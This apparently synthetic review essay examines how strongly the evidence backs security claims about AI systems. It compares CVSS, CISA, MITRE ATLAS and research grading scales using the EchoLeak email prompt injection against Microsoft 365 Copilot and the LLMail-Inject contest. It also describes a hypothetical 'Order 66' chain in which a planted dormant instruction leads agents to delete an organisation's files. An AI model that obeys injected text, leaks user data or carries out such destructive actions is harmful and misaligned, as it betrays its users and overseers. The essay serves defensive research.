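# Evidence Standards for Security Claims About AI Systems: Argued Mechanisms, Reproduced Attacks and Observed Exploitation

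## What a security claim about an AI system says

A security claim about an AI system is a statement that a given attacker can, or cannot, make the system do something it should not, under stated conditions. Researchers make such claims in papers, companies make them in advisories and product announcements, and newspapers repeat both. The evidence for a claim may be only an argument from the system's design, or it may be a laboratory experiment, a test against a product that people use, or traces left by real attackers.

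Many of these claims concern products built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue the text they receive. A company that turns such a model into an assistant writes instructions for it, connects it to the user's email and files, and often adds tools, which are functions the model can trigger, such as sending a message. The company's instructions, the user's question and the documents the assistant looks up all reach the model as text, so an outsider who can get a document looked up can try to include instructions in it.

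Suppose an assistant reads its user's email. A stranger sends the user a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it and sends private data back to the stranger. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the security firm Aim Security built such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

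A headline might state the claim as "Hackers can use email to make AI assistants leak your data." Nobody could test that sentence, because it doesn't specify which assistant, which hackers, or how often. It also covers more than one case, since *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related demonstration against ChatGPT Deep Research, a research agent that users can connect to Gmail. The headline also gives no date, so it could have run unchanged in June 2025, a month after Microsoft had repaired Copilot.

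### Kinds of attack

The email case is a prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions in text a model reads so that the model follows them. A prompt injection is indirect when the text comes from a web page, email or file. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Three other kinds of attack are older than today's chatbots. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it. Altered images have led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, for example. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes some of the data from which a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of an attacker who buys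 domains on a training dataset's list of web addresses and replaces their content. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small white square in an image. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the model itself.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Reddy and Gujral list a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT among their examples of prompt injection, whereas Vassilev and colleagues reserve "jailbreak" for attacks by the system's own user on the limits its developer set. The distinction is worth keeping because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email case.

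### The parts of a claim

A security claim that someone else can check names a target and its version. GPT-4o-mini is a model, while Microsoft 365 Copilot is a product that combines a model with filters, permissions and connections to other services, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. The version is harder to specify. The official record of the Copilot flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of numbered flaws, has a field for the affected version. In the copy at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, that field contains a dash. Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers and customers have no version number to look up, so a claim about it has to give a date instead.

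The claim also needs to specify the attacker's access and knowledge. Access may mean sending queries to the model, planting text in documents it will read, controlling some of its training data, or changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing, with grey-box attacks in between. An attacker can have limited access but know a good deal about the system. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 people tried to attack a simulated email assistant. They could submit emails but could not see the assistant's replies. The organisers explained how the defences worked and how the assistant chose which emails to read, but withheld its system prompt (the standing instructions from its designer)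 and the exact names of its tools.

The next part of a security claim is the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues sort goals by what the attacker breaks: the system's availability, the integrity of its output, the privacy of its data or, for systems that generate text and images, the limits on misuse. Experts can disagree about what an attacker could achieve even when they agree that a flaw exists. Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to the GCVE record, both rated it as reachable over a network, easy to carry out and seriously harmful to confidentiality. They disagreed on whether the attacker could also tamper with data and whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component.

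Headlines leave out a security claim's conditions first. Reddy and Gujral call the Copilot attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim need not click on anything. Their threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, can reach and wants, still includes conditions. The victim must have Copilot switched on, with permission to read mail and files. The attacker's message must get past the spam filter. The victim must also ask Copilot a question at least occasionally, because Copilot reads the message only when answering. These conditions are ordinary in an office that has bought the product.

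The definition of success can change a result more than any of these factors. In the contest, an email succeeded if the assistant retrieved it, no defence flagged it, and the assistant then called its email tool with the right address and content. Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, some 3,000 met these conditions. Another 21,400 produced exactly the right tool call but were flagged by a defence. If the organisers had judged only the model's behaviour and ignored the defences, they would have counted eight times as many successes from the same emails.

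The last part of a security claim is how often the attack works, which needs a denominator. Under 1% of those submissions succeeded. But about one in six of the teams that tried eventually succeeded in the part of the contest where the attacker had to extract a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the model and all the defences running together. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to count teams when they compare defences, because the share of successful submissions depends partly on where contestants focused their effort.

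With these parts in place, the email claim can take a testable form:

> Between 9 December 2024 and 3 February 2025, teams of outsiders tried to extract a profit forecast from a simulated email assistant that ran GPT-4o-mini behind all of the contest's defences. They could submit emails without penalty for failing, received feedback on each attempt, and knew roughly how the defences worked, but could not see the assistant's replies. An attempt succeeded if the assistant retrieved the team's email when the user asked about the second-quarter budget, no defence flagged that email, and the assistant sent the forecast from another email to a specified outside address. About one in six of the teams that tried succeeded at least once.

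This is duller than the headline, and it does not extend to Copilot. It does give a second team something to check.

### Existence, rate and absence

Security claims come in three logical forms, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another. A threat model allows a set of attacks, each with some probability of succeeding. An existence claim is that at least one of these attacks works. A rate claim is that a stated share of attempts from a stated sample succeed. An absence claim is that no allowed attack works, or that none works more often than some small tolerance.

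One well-documented success is enough for an existence claim. A rate claim needs a sample and may not hold outside it. For example, contestants who write attack emails for prize money may be better or worse at it than criminals. An absence claim covers every attack that fits the threat model, including those nobody has thought of, so a single counterexample disproves it and no number of failed attempts can prove it.

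*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same argument about tests of AI models' abilities. A test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a different method may draw out abilities that the first one missed. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws on a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The reasoning also applies to attacks, which may fail because the attacker is weak rather than because the defence is strong. Barnett and Thiergart accept that if testers could reliably outdo every real attacker, their failure to find a way in would, in principle, be evidence of security, but they doubt that current testing comes close.

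In the contest's second phase, which drew 90,916 submissions in all, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with every defence running. That success rate of zero applies only to those contestants over five weeks. It is good evidence that the combination is hard to beat, but it doesn't show that no email could beat it. Vassilev and colleagues add that an evaluation captures one moment and may underestimate what someone with more time, money or luck would find.

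### Vulnerability, exploit and proof of concept

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is a program, a file or, for a language model, ordinary prose that uses that weakness. A proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack, often under simplified conditions. Exploitation in the wild means that real attackers use an attack on systems they have no permission to test.

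GCVE's notes warn that a published proof of concept is a public exploit and not exploitation, though readers take the two words as forms of one. Reddy and Gujral call the Copilot attack a "real-world" exploit in their full title, which is fair in the sense that Aim Security demonstrated it on a real product and not on a laboratory model. But their timeline runs from a researchers' proof of concept in January 2025 through a repair in May to publication on 11 June, and they report no evidence that anyone used the attack on a customer.

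The vulnerability in an AI product can also be hard to locate. A conventional flaw is often a mistake in particular lines of code, which the vendor corrects. The Copilot attack got past several separate safeguards, each of which Microsoft could strengthen. But it also relied on a property that Reddy and Gujral attribute to language models in general, which is that they treat anything in their input as a possible instruction. A vendor that reports such a vulnerability as fixed may therefore have stopped only the published attack and left the underlying weakness in place.

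### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

Researchers usually address doubt about an experiment by running it again. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes a large share of computing research, defines three terms for this in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Researchers repeat a result when they reliably obtain it again themselves. A different team reproduces the result if it uses the original team's artifacts, meaning the code, data, prompts and logs behind the result, and replicates it if it uses artifacts it developed entirely on its own.

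In the email case, Aim Security would repeat its result by sending its message to the same assistant again. Another firm would reproduce the result by using Aim Security's message and set-up, and would replicate it by writing its own message and building its own test. Replication is the stronger check because a mistake in the original set-up cannot carry over into the new one.

The words "reproduced" and "replicated" need care in older papers, because ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped their meanings to match other sciences. A result that earned a "replicated" badge in 2019 would count as reproduced today. The conferences of ETAPS, a European group in software research, still base their badges on the 2020 definitions. None of these definitions requires identical numbers. The original version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* requires agreement within a tolerance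 that suits the type of experiment, and the main claims must still hold.

All three are harder with AI systems than with ordinary software. Repetition is harder because language models usually pick each next word partly by chance, so the same email can succeed on one try and fail on the next with nothing changed. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in twenty, a single try has a 95% chance of failing, and twenty tries have a 36% chance of all failing. Most conventional programs give the same output for the same input, so a tester can learn a lot from one careful rerun.

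Attacks on hosted AI products are hard to reproduce because the host can change the model, the filters or the system prompt at any time without telling anyone, and outsiders have no copy of the old version. With a conventional program, a tester can usually install last year's release and attack that. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so nobody outside the company can now rerun the January 2025 attack on the system as it then stood. When a later attempt fails, the original report may have been wrong, the product may have changed, or the second team may have been unlucky.

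Companies also keep much of the system closed. Most do not release the weights of their leading models, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. Outsiders can query these models but cannot inspect their weights, and Vassilev and colleagues note that even query access varies, for instance in whether testers can adjust the randomness of the output. The email contest was unusually open, but Microsoft would not release one of the defences, a classifier it uses in production, so Abdelnabi and colleagues published the classifier's verdict on every submission. Other researchers can use those verdicts to recompute the contest's statistics, but they cannot rebuild the full set of defences and run it again.

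Finally, someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and a team that replicates a result with its own materials may also use its own judge. This was easy in the email contest, because a program could check whether the assistant sent the right figure to the right address. A jailbreak is harder to judge, because someone must decide whether the reply actually gives the help that the developer meant to withhold, and two judges can reach different success rates from the same replies. Even the contest needed judgement to decide which submissions were attacks at all. The organisers had a language model label them, then checked 200 of its labels and agreed with 198.

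## Labels for the strength of evidence behind a claim

A security claim can specify its target, attacker, goal and success rate exactly and still have little evidence behind it. Standards bodies, government agencies and researchers have created scales for rating the strength of evidence, and at least eight of them can apply to attacks on AI systems. Their labels sound so similar that a reader could easily mistake "proof-of-concept", "feasible" and "Level A" for the same level on a single scale.

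Labels for the strength of evidence come from scales that measure different things: whether the flaw is real, whether a working exploit exists, whether attackers use it, how realistic the test was, and where the researchers published. Some scales apply to a single flaw in a named product, while others apply to a general technique, one step of an attack, or a whole paper. The same attack can therefore correctly get a top label on one scale and a bottom label on another.

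### Whether the flaw is real

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The Copilot flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Most of a score reflects fixed properties of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network.

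In version 3.1, whoever scored a flaw could also set a metric called report confidence. *Report Confidence*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, defines it as the degree of confidence that the vulnerability exists and that the known technical details are credible. Its values were Unknown, Reasonable and Confirmed. "Reasonable" required reasonable confidence that the bug was reproducible and that at least one of its effects could be verified, which a proof of concept might provide. "Confirmed" required a detailed report or a working reproduction, and either source code that outsiders could check or acknowledgement of the flaw by the code's author or vendor.

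Outsiders cannot read the source code of a hosted product such as Copilot, so for most commercial AI assistants "Confirmed" would mean that the vendor agreed with the claim. The metric also used "reproducible" more loosely than ACM does, because a second demonstration by the original team could count.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists report confidence among the metrics it retired. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a blog post by the security vendor Finite State about the preview of version 4.0, says the metric added little because scorers almost always gave it the same value. That is one company's reading, but it is plausible for ordinary software, where a vendor has often acknowledged a flaw by the time anyone scores it. It is less persuasive for AI systems, because an attack that works one time in twenty can leave people unsure for some time whether the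 reported flaw exists, and CVSS no longer has a place to record that doubt.

### Whether a working exploit exists

Version 4.0 kept a metric for exploits and renamed it exploit maturity. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* gives three substantive values, each of which depends on the threat intelligence available to the scorer:

- Unreported means that the scorer knows of no public proof-of-concept code, no reported attempts to exploit the flaw, and no publicly available tool that makes exploiting it easier.
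- Proof-of-Concept means that such code is public, but the scorer still knows of no attempts and no such tool.
- Attacked means either that someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or that tools to simplify attacks exist, publicly or privately. An exploit toolkit is the example given.

Two of these names are misleading. "Unreported" describes only what the scorer knows, so someone may already have a working exploit. Aim Security built its attack on Copilot in January 2025, but an outside scorer would have had to choose "Unreported" until the attack was published in June. A vulnerability can also be labelled "Attacked" before any attack has happened if a toolkit for exploiting it is on sale.

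In earlier versions of the metric, the lowest value, "Unproven", covered flaws with no exploit code and flaws with only a theoretical exploit. The two values above proof of concept depended partly on how reliably the exploit worked. "Functional" code worked in most situations where the flaw existed, while "High" covered, among other cases, code that worked in every situation. Version 4.0 doesn't distinguish exploits by reliability, so a malicious email that succeeds once in twenty tries gets the same label as one that succeeds every time. That distinction matters for attacks on language models, where the success rate is often the main thing in dispute.

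The metric has a fourth value, Not Defined, for when nobody has chosen one of the others. According to version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, unset threat metrics default to the values that assume the highest severity, which for exploit maturity is Attacked. A flaw with no maturity value therefore gets the same score as if attackers were already using it, and the score falls only when someone records that no such attacks are known.

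This default is a sensible precaution for an administrator deciding what to repair first, but it misleads a reader who treats the score as evidence, because it affects the score in the same way as a documented attack. The default is not rare, because as of 2024 the US National Vulnerability Database supplied base scores, which cover only a flaw's fixed properties, and left the time-dependent part to others. Its analysts also assumed the worst when a vendor announced a flaw but withheld the details needed to score it. A high score can therefore reflect missing information about both the flaw and its exploitation. The full string of metric values, which FIRST requires publishers to give alongside the score, at least shows whether anyone set the exploit metric.

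### Whether attackers use it

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, and an entry in it is the closest thing to an official finding that real attackers have used a flaw. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out three criteria for an entry: the flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence of active exploitation in the wild, and there must be a clear remedy, such as a vendor update.

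CISA defines active exploitation as executing malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. The attacker must intend to succeed, but failed attempts count, even on systems that turn out not to be vulnerable. Attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to detect intruders, also count. CISA classes even successful ones as attempts because the attacker gets no information from a real target. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and proofs of concept do not count. An entry in CISA's catalogue is therefore strong evidence that attackers have tried to exploit the flaw, but it does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed.

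CISA's test is narrower than the similar CVSS value, "Attacked". A private toolkit for exploiting a flaw is enough for that value, whereas CISA would also need evidence that someone had used the toolkit in an attack.

The absence of an AI flaw from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence that attackers haven't exploited it. Many attacks on language models never get the CVE number that a listing requires, because they exploit a general tendency of models rather than a flaw in one product. CISA's definition of exploitation refers to malicious code, and CISA leaves open whether an email in plain English counts when a model follows its instructions. CISA also lists a flaw only when the affected organisation has a clear action to take. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

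CISA has also changed how agencies must respond to a listing. Its older directive required civilian federal agencies to repair every listed flaw within set periods. In a new directive issued in June, CISA (2026) tells agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that a listing is now one of four criteria for deciding how urgent a repair is. The others include whether the affected system is publicly exposed and whether an attacker can fully automate the attack. The definition of exploitation matters as much as before, but agencies now consider a listing together with the circumstances of the particular system.

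### How realistic the test was

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use or might use against AI systems. In September 2025, MITRE added a field called technique maturity, which gives the level of evidence behind a technique's use (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The field has three levels. A technique is Feasible if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if a red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker) or another demonstration has shown that it is effective on a realistic AI-enabled system. It is Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

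Whether a claim belongs in the middle level depends on what counts as "realistic". Copilot clearly qualifies because people use it at work. A simulated email assistant with real defences might also qualify, but the definition leaves this unclear.

The label also applies to the technique as a whole. Indirect prompt injection is a single entry in ATLAS, so one confirmed theft from any company's assistant would justify the label Realized, regardless of whether Copilot had been attacked. The label therefore does not show that a particular product is under attack or that a new variant of the technique works.

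*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the ATLAS website now has a technique maturity filter to help users prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". This use differs slightly from the one in the definition, since a technique may stay at Feasible for years either because attackers have no interest in it or because nobody has caught them using it. ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, so anyone who cites a maturity level needs to give the date.

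*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* has a finer scale, which its author built to keep laboratory results apart from incidents. There are four levels:

- Level A is a controlled experiment. Researchers deliberately build a backdoor or a way of extracting data and measure how well it works, preferably with public methods or code.
- Level B is an observation of a real system or a released product. An unmodified framework, official model or public package behaves in a way that matters for security, but nobody has established malicious intent or how widespread the behaviour is.
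- Level C is a confirmed incident in the wild. The deployed product proves to be malicious, or user information leaks, or the mechanism in question compromises or damages a real system outside a laboratory.
- Level D is a hypothesis, in which someone asserts a capability or a motive without any reproducible observation.

A separate code, M, marks sources that only supply a method or terminology. Evidence of real-world harm gets stronger from A to C, but D ranks below all three. The main purpose of these labels is to stop readers from concluding that a developer released a poisoned model when researchers had poisoned a copy of it in their own laboratory.

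In *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat realism as a question of measurement. They wrote their four-level ladder for language models that write, repair and check software, but it also applies fairly well to attacks. The ladder is unusual in specifying the strongest claim someone may make at each level.

| Level | Minimum evidence | What it can support | Typical failure |
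|---|---|---|---|
| E1, illustrative | Prompts, outputs and manual inspection of chosen examples | The thing is feasible in the cases shown | Cherry-picked cases, no denominator |
| E2, controlled benchmark | Fixed data, baselines, repeated runs, a suitable metric and a disclosed configuration | Comparisons under that benchmark's conditions | Leaked test data, weak tests, the wrong metric |
| E3, realistic and executable | A versioned software project, tests that run, security checks that match the threat model, and logs of tools and budget | Effectiveness on the projects and environments sampled | Hidden effects of the surrounding software, set-ups that nobody can rebuild |
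| E4, operational | Real users over time, costs, incidents or maintenance records, access controls and an audit trail | Usefulness and risk in the deployment observed | Unrepresentative deployments, rare events that the period missed |

Lin and colleagues warn that a higher level is not better in every respect. A large benchmark may give a more precise comparison than a small deployment, but the deployment is better evidence about conditions outside the laboratory. They also hold that two scores at the same level are comparable only if researchers control or analyse every difference in set-up, including the tools, the number of retries and the amount of human help. Two E2 success rates for nominally the same email attack may therefore not be comparable.

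The evidence ladder comes with a separate ranking of how much an AI agent is allowed to do, from reading and explaining up to changing shared files, credentials or live systems. Agents that can act need stronger evidence of their security than read-only agents, so an assistant that can send email needs stronger evidence than one that can only summarise it, even if both run on the same model.

### Where and how the researchers published

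Literature reviews often need a grade that a reader can assign quickly to dozens of papers, and where a paper appeared is the quickest thing to check. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, grades its sources this way. It gives an A to peer-reviewed work with artifacts or formal proofs, a B to peer-reviewed work without artifacts, a C to preprints and similar papers by credible authors, and a D to industry reports.

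The letter grade is only a proxy for the strength of the evidence, because peer reviewers don't normally run the attack, and even published code may go unused. Dehghantanha partly allows for this by separately recording whether a source includes a live demonstration or measurements, and whether its artifacts would let others reproduce the work. Those fields are closer than the letter grade to what a defender wants to know.

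The proxy also puts the people most likely to see real attacks at a disadvantage. Security firms and vendors investigate incidents and usually publish in their own reports and blogs. A careful account of a theft from a real company would therefore get a D, while a peer-reviewed experiment on a toy assistant would get an A if its code were shared. The review concludes that the evidence for attacks on tools and retrieval comes mostly from grade A and B sources, while the evidence for defences against attacks between agents is largely grade C. That conclusion describes the maturity of the academic literature and doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

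*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates publication status from method. It uses three tiers for status, treating peer-reviewed findings as strongest, laboratory reports as intermediate, and findings that appear only in preprints as provisional. Of the 50 papers it reviewed, 37 were preprints and 10 were peer-reviewed, so ignoring preprints would exclude most of the literature it reviewed.

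For method they name six evidence types, which they do not rank:

- A Survey reviews existing work systematically or partly so.
- A Benchmark is a reproducible set of tests with defined tasks or metrics.
- A Prototype is a working system or defence with an experimental evaluation.
- An Empirical Study may be a red-team exercise, an audit or a set of measurements.
- Deployment Experience means lessons from real operations.
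- A Formal Model is a mathematical or logical analysis with explicit guarantees.

Chen and colleagues counted 15 empirical studies, 11 prototypes, 10 benchmarks and 3 formal models, but only one paper that contributed direct deployment experience. That imbalance is probably the most useful finding from any of these research scales, because it shows what kind of evidence is missing, which a ranking of the existing papers would not have revealed. But the types are coarse. "Empirical Study" covers both an exercise against a laboratory model and an audit of a product with millions of users, and no type is reserved for attacks by real criminals.

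### Evidence for each link of an attack

Most serious attacks have several steps, and researchers have usually tested some of them separately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an extreme case, which it names "Order 66" after the fictional command that turns a trusted army against those it served. In this scenario, someone spreads a dormant instruction to many agents, for example inside a popular add-on. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates it, and the agents use their legitimate access to delete files and backups across an organisation.

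Each ingredient has some evidence. Researchers have built models with dormant behaviour in the laboratory and planted lasting instructions in agents' memory. In real operations, malicious packages have appeared and agents have broken out of their permitted boundaries. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an event that went through the whole sequence.

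In such cases, the paper treats the attack as a chain of links and labels each link with the level of the strongest evidence for it. If every link has experimental or real-world evidence, each component of the attack is feasible, but this does not establish that the whole chain has ever occurred. The chain gets Level C only if a single real observation covers all its defining steps, so several Level C incidents that each cover a different part are not enough.

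The rule is stricter than a weakest-link rule, under which a chain made entirely of Level A links would be Level A. Under the paper's rule, such a chain remains a constructed scenario until someone runs it from end to end. The extra strictness is justified because a step that often works in isolation may rarely work after the step before it.

In the email contest, the defences flagged most of the emails that had produced exactly the right tool call. Those emails alone would have been excellent evidence that an email can steer the model. Separate tests might have shown that other emails evade the defences, but neither finding would have established that a single email could do both.

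The paper lists five conditions that must all hold for data to be stolen: the system has access to a secret, something triggers the malicious behaviour, the system has authority to act, the data has a permitted way out, and the attacker can receive and decode it. Aim Security's demonstration against Copilot is stronger evidence than separate tests would have been, because it covered the whole route from the incoming message to the outgoing data on the real product. It does not show that a criminal has used the attack on a customer.

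To support a claim about a particular mechanism, an incident must also have been caused by that mechanism. A file leak could result from a planted instruction, a backdoor in the model or ordinary malware, and the logs might look alike in all three cases. The paper therefore counts a real event as an observation of the full chain only if there is enough evidence to tell these causes apart.

The author applied similar caution to the individual sources. A published ledger lists, for each source, the links it supports, its test environment and its limitations. A laboratory success never counts as an incident, and a news story cannot raise the level of the event it reports. The grades are still one person's judgement, but a reader who disagrees with an entry can see the basis for it.

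Readers can follow the rule and still take seriously an attack that nobody has seen in full. The paper calls the Order 66 scenario technically credible, component by component, and recommends defences against it now. None of the four letters expresses this position, which lies between "this has happened" and "this is speculation". A sentence can express it by naming which links in the attack have evidence and what kind.

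### The email attack on every scale

The differences are easiest to see with one attack. Suppose first that someone had argued, before January 2025, that an assistant like Copilot must be open to malicious emails because it reads them alongside its instructions, and had tried nothing. This is an argued mechanism, an attack inferred from how a system is built which nobody has yet run against it. Then take the Copilot attack itself after its publication on 11 June 2025, and the successes against GPT-4o-mini in the email contest. On the evidence of each case alone, the published definitions lead to these labels:

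| Scale | Argued, never run | Copilot attack | Contest successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 report confidence | Below Reasonable | Confirmed, by the vendor | Does not apply |
| CVSS 4.0 exploit maturity | Unreported | Proof-of-Concept if a working message is public, otherwise Unreported | Does not apply |
| CISA catalogue | Does not qualify | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| MITRE ATLAS | No level | Demonstrated | Feasible, perhaps Demonstrated |
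| *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | Level D | Level B | Level A |
| Lin and colleagues | Below E1 | E1 | E2 |
| Dehghantanha | A to D, depending on where it appeared | D for Aim Security's own report | A if peer-reviewed, otherwise C |
| Chen and colleagues, evidence type | Formal Model if it has explicit guarantees, otherwise none | Empirical Study | Empirical Study or Benchmark |

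CVSS and the CISA catalogue do not apply to the contest because it tested an assistant built for the occasion, so there was no product flaw to score or list. Some of the other entries are debatable. For example, the contest had features of E3 because a program checked what the assistant did, but the assistant and its mailbox were simulated.

The relative ranking of the Copilot attack and the contest depends on the scale. On ATLAS, the Copilot attack ranks at least as high as the contest because its target was a real product. On Lin and colleagues' ladder, it ranks lower because a demonstration without a count of attempts supports only a claim of feasibility, whereas the contest recorded hundreds of thousands of attempts under known conditions. Both rankings are right, because a company running Copilot in June 2025 would have learned more from the demonstration, while someone choosing between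 defences learns more from the contest.

Single letters are the easiest labels to misread because their meanings vary between scales. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, C is the strongest level of evidence, a confirmed real-world incident. In Dehghantanha's review, C is the second-lowest grade and means a preprint. In CVSS notation, C stands for Confirmed, the top value of report confidence. A security firm's sound investigation of a real theft would be Level C in the first paper and grade D in Dehghantanha's review. Similarly, A can mean a laboratory experiment, a peer-reviewed paper with artifacts or, in CVSS 4.0, a flaw under attack. A label is useful only with the name of its scale and, for anything that can change, a date. For the Copilot attack, "confirmed by the vendor, demonstrated on the live product, no known use by attackers as of June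 2025" is about as short as an accurate label can be.

The scales differ most in how they treat an attack that someone has argued for but never run. ATLAS has no level for it, because its lowest level already requires a working demonstration in research. That is defensible in a catalogue of what attackers do, but it means users cannot use the maturity filter to distinguish an attack that experts expect from one that nobody has considered. CVSS once named theoretical exploits explicitly and now places them under Unreported, together with flaws that someone may be exploiting unnoticed. Level D groups a careful derivation with a guess about somebody's motives, yet under Dehghantanha's scheme the same derivation would get an A if it came with a formal proof and passed peer review. Readers still have to examine the argument for a mechanism, whether it receives the highest grade, the lowest or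 none.

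## Arguments from architecture and mathematical proof

A researcher can infer that an attack is possible without running it. The researcher lists what a system takes in, what it does with each input and what it can do as a result, then looks for a path from something an outsider controls to something the outsider should not be able to cause. If every step on that path follows from the design, the inference applies to every system with the same design, including untested ones. A mathematical proof works the same way, except that its author states the assumptions exactly and readers can check each step.

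### Instructions and data in one stream

The main example concerns prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published a clear version of the argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which security staff have known about for nearly 30 years.

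Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, the database may run part of that text as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains.

David C argues that language models have no equivalent. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. His argument has four premises:

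1. The application puts its own instructions and the outsider's text into a single prompt.
2. The model has no built-in distinction between the two. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.
3. Nothing else in the application reliably restores the distinction.
4. The application acts on the model's output, for instance by calling a tool.

If all four hold, an outsider's text may make the application act on the outsider's behalf. In the worst case, the outsider can do whatever someone with direct access to the application's tools could do.

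Anyone who knows how a product works can check whether it mixes instructions with outside text, as an assistant that reads emails or web pages does. The indirect form of the attack doesn't apply to a chatbot that sees only what its user types.

These models process text without a built-in distinction between instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that a model converts a given token into the same list of numbers whether the developer or an attacker wrote it, and attaches no label recording the source. Developers often mark where their instructions begin and end, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) notes that these markers are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them.

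The weakest premise is that nothing else reliably restores the distinction. A model without a built-in boundary can still learn one. Developers train models to give priority to the system's instructions, mark outside text as data, and run detectors for injected instructions. David C accurately describes these measures as laying a distinction over a technology that inherently lacks one, but experiments are needed to measure how often the learned distinction fails. He is suitably cautious in concluding that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection as developers fixed SQL injection.

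An application's designers decide whether it acts on the model's output. Bhattarai and Vu propose that the model should only suggest actions from a fixed list, and that an ordinary program should then allow or refuse each one. Injected text can influence the model's suggestions but not the program's rules, because the program doesn't read the text. David C recommends safeguards like this and cites the rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Neither measure prevents every harm, since an assistant with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

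The argument establishes a class of weakness, but it can't show whether an attacker can make a particular product cause a particular harm, or how reliably. All four premises were true of Microsoft 365 Copilot when Aim Security's email attack worked on it. They were also true of the simulated assistant in the email contest, but nobody beat that assistant in the second phase when it ran GPT-4o-mini with every defence. The premises therefore can't explain why the outcomes differed.

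On the other hand, the argument still applies after a vendor updates its product. Even after Microsoft's repair, Copilot reads outside text alongside its instructions, so testers can use the argument to decide where to look next. Buyers can also use it to decide what to ask about a product nobody has tested.

### Turning the argument into a theorem

Several researchers have tried to prove that the weakness is unavoidable. Their results are easy to overstate because three different claims sound alike: that some input would succeed as an attack, that an attacker can find that input with the access and time available, and that the attacker would gain more from the attack than they put into it. Encryption depends on the difference between the first two, because a key that opens the file always exists but nobody can find it by guessing.

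Bhattarai and Vu state the single-stream argument as a theorem with two assumptions. The first is that trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model in one stream. The second is that the system tells them apart using only the content and the model's computation, without a label verified by a trusted component outside the model. They conclude that some text from an attacker will pass as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

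The proof is only a sketch: any rule for judging text by its content is a heuristic, and attackers can write text to satisfy a heuristic. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. A model that ignored all instructions would be useless, but it would meet both assumptions and nobody could fool it.

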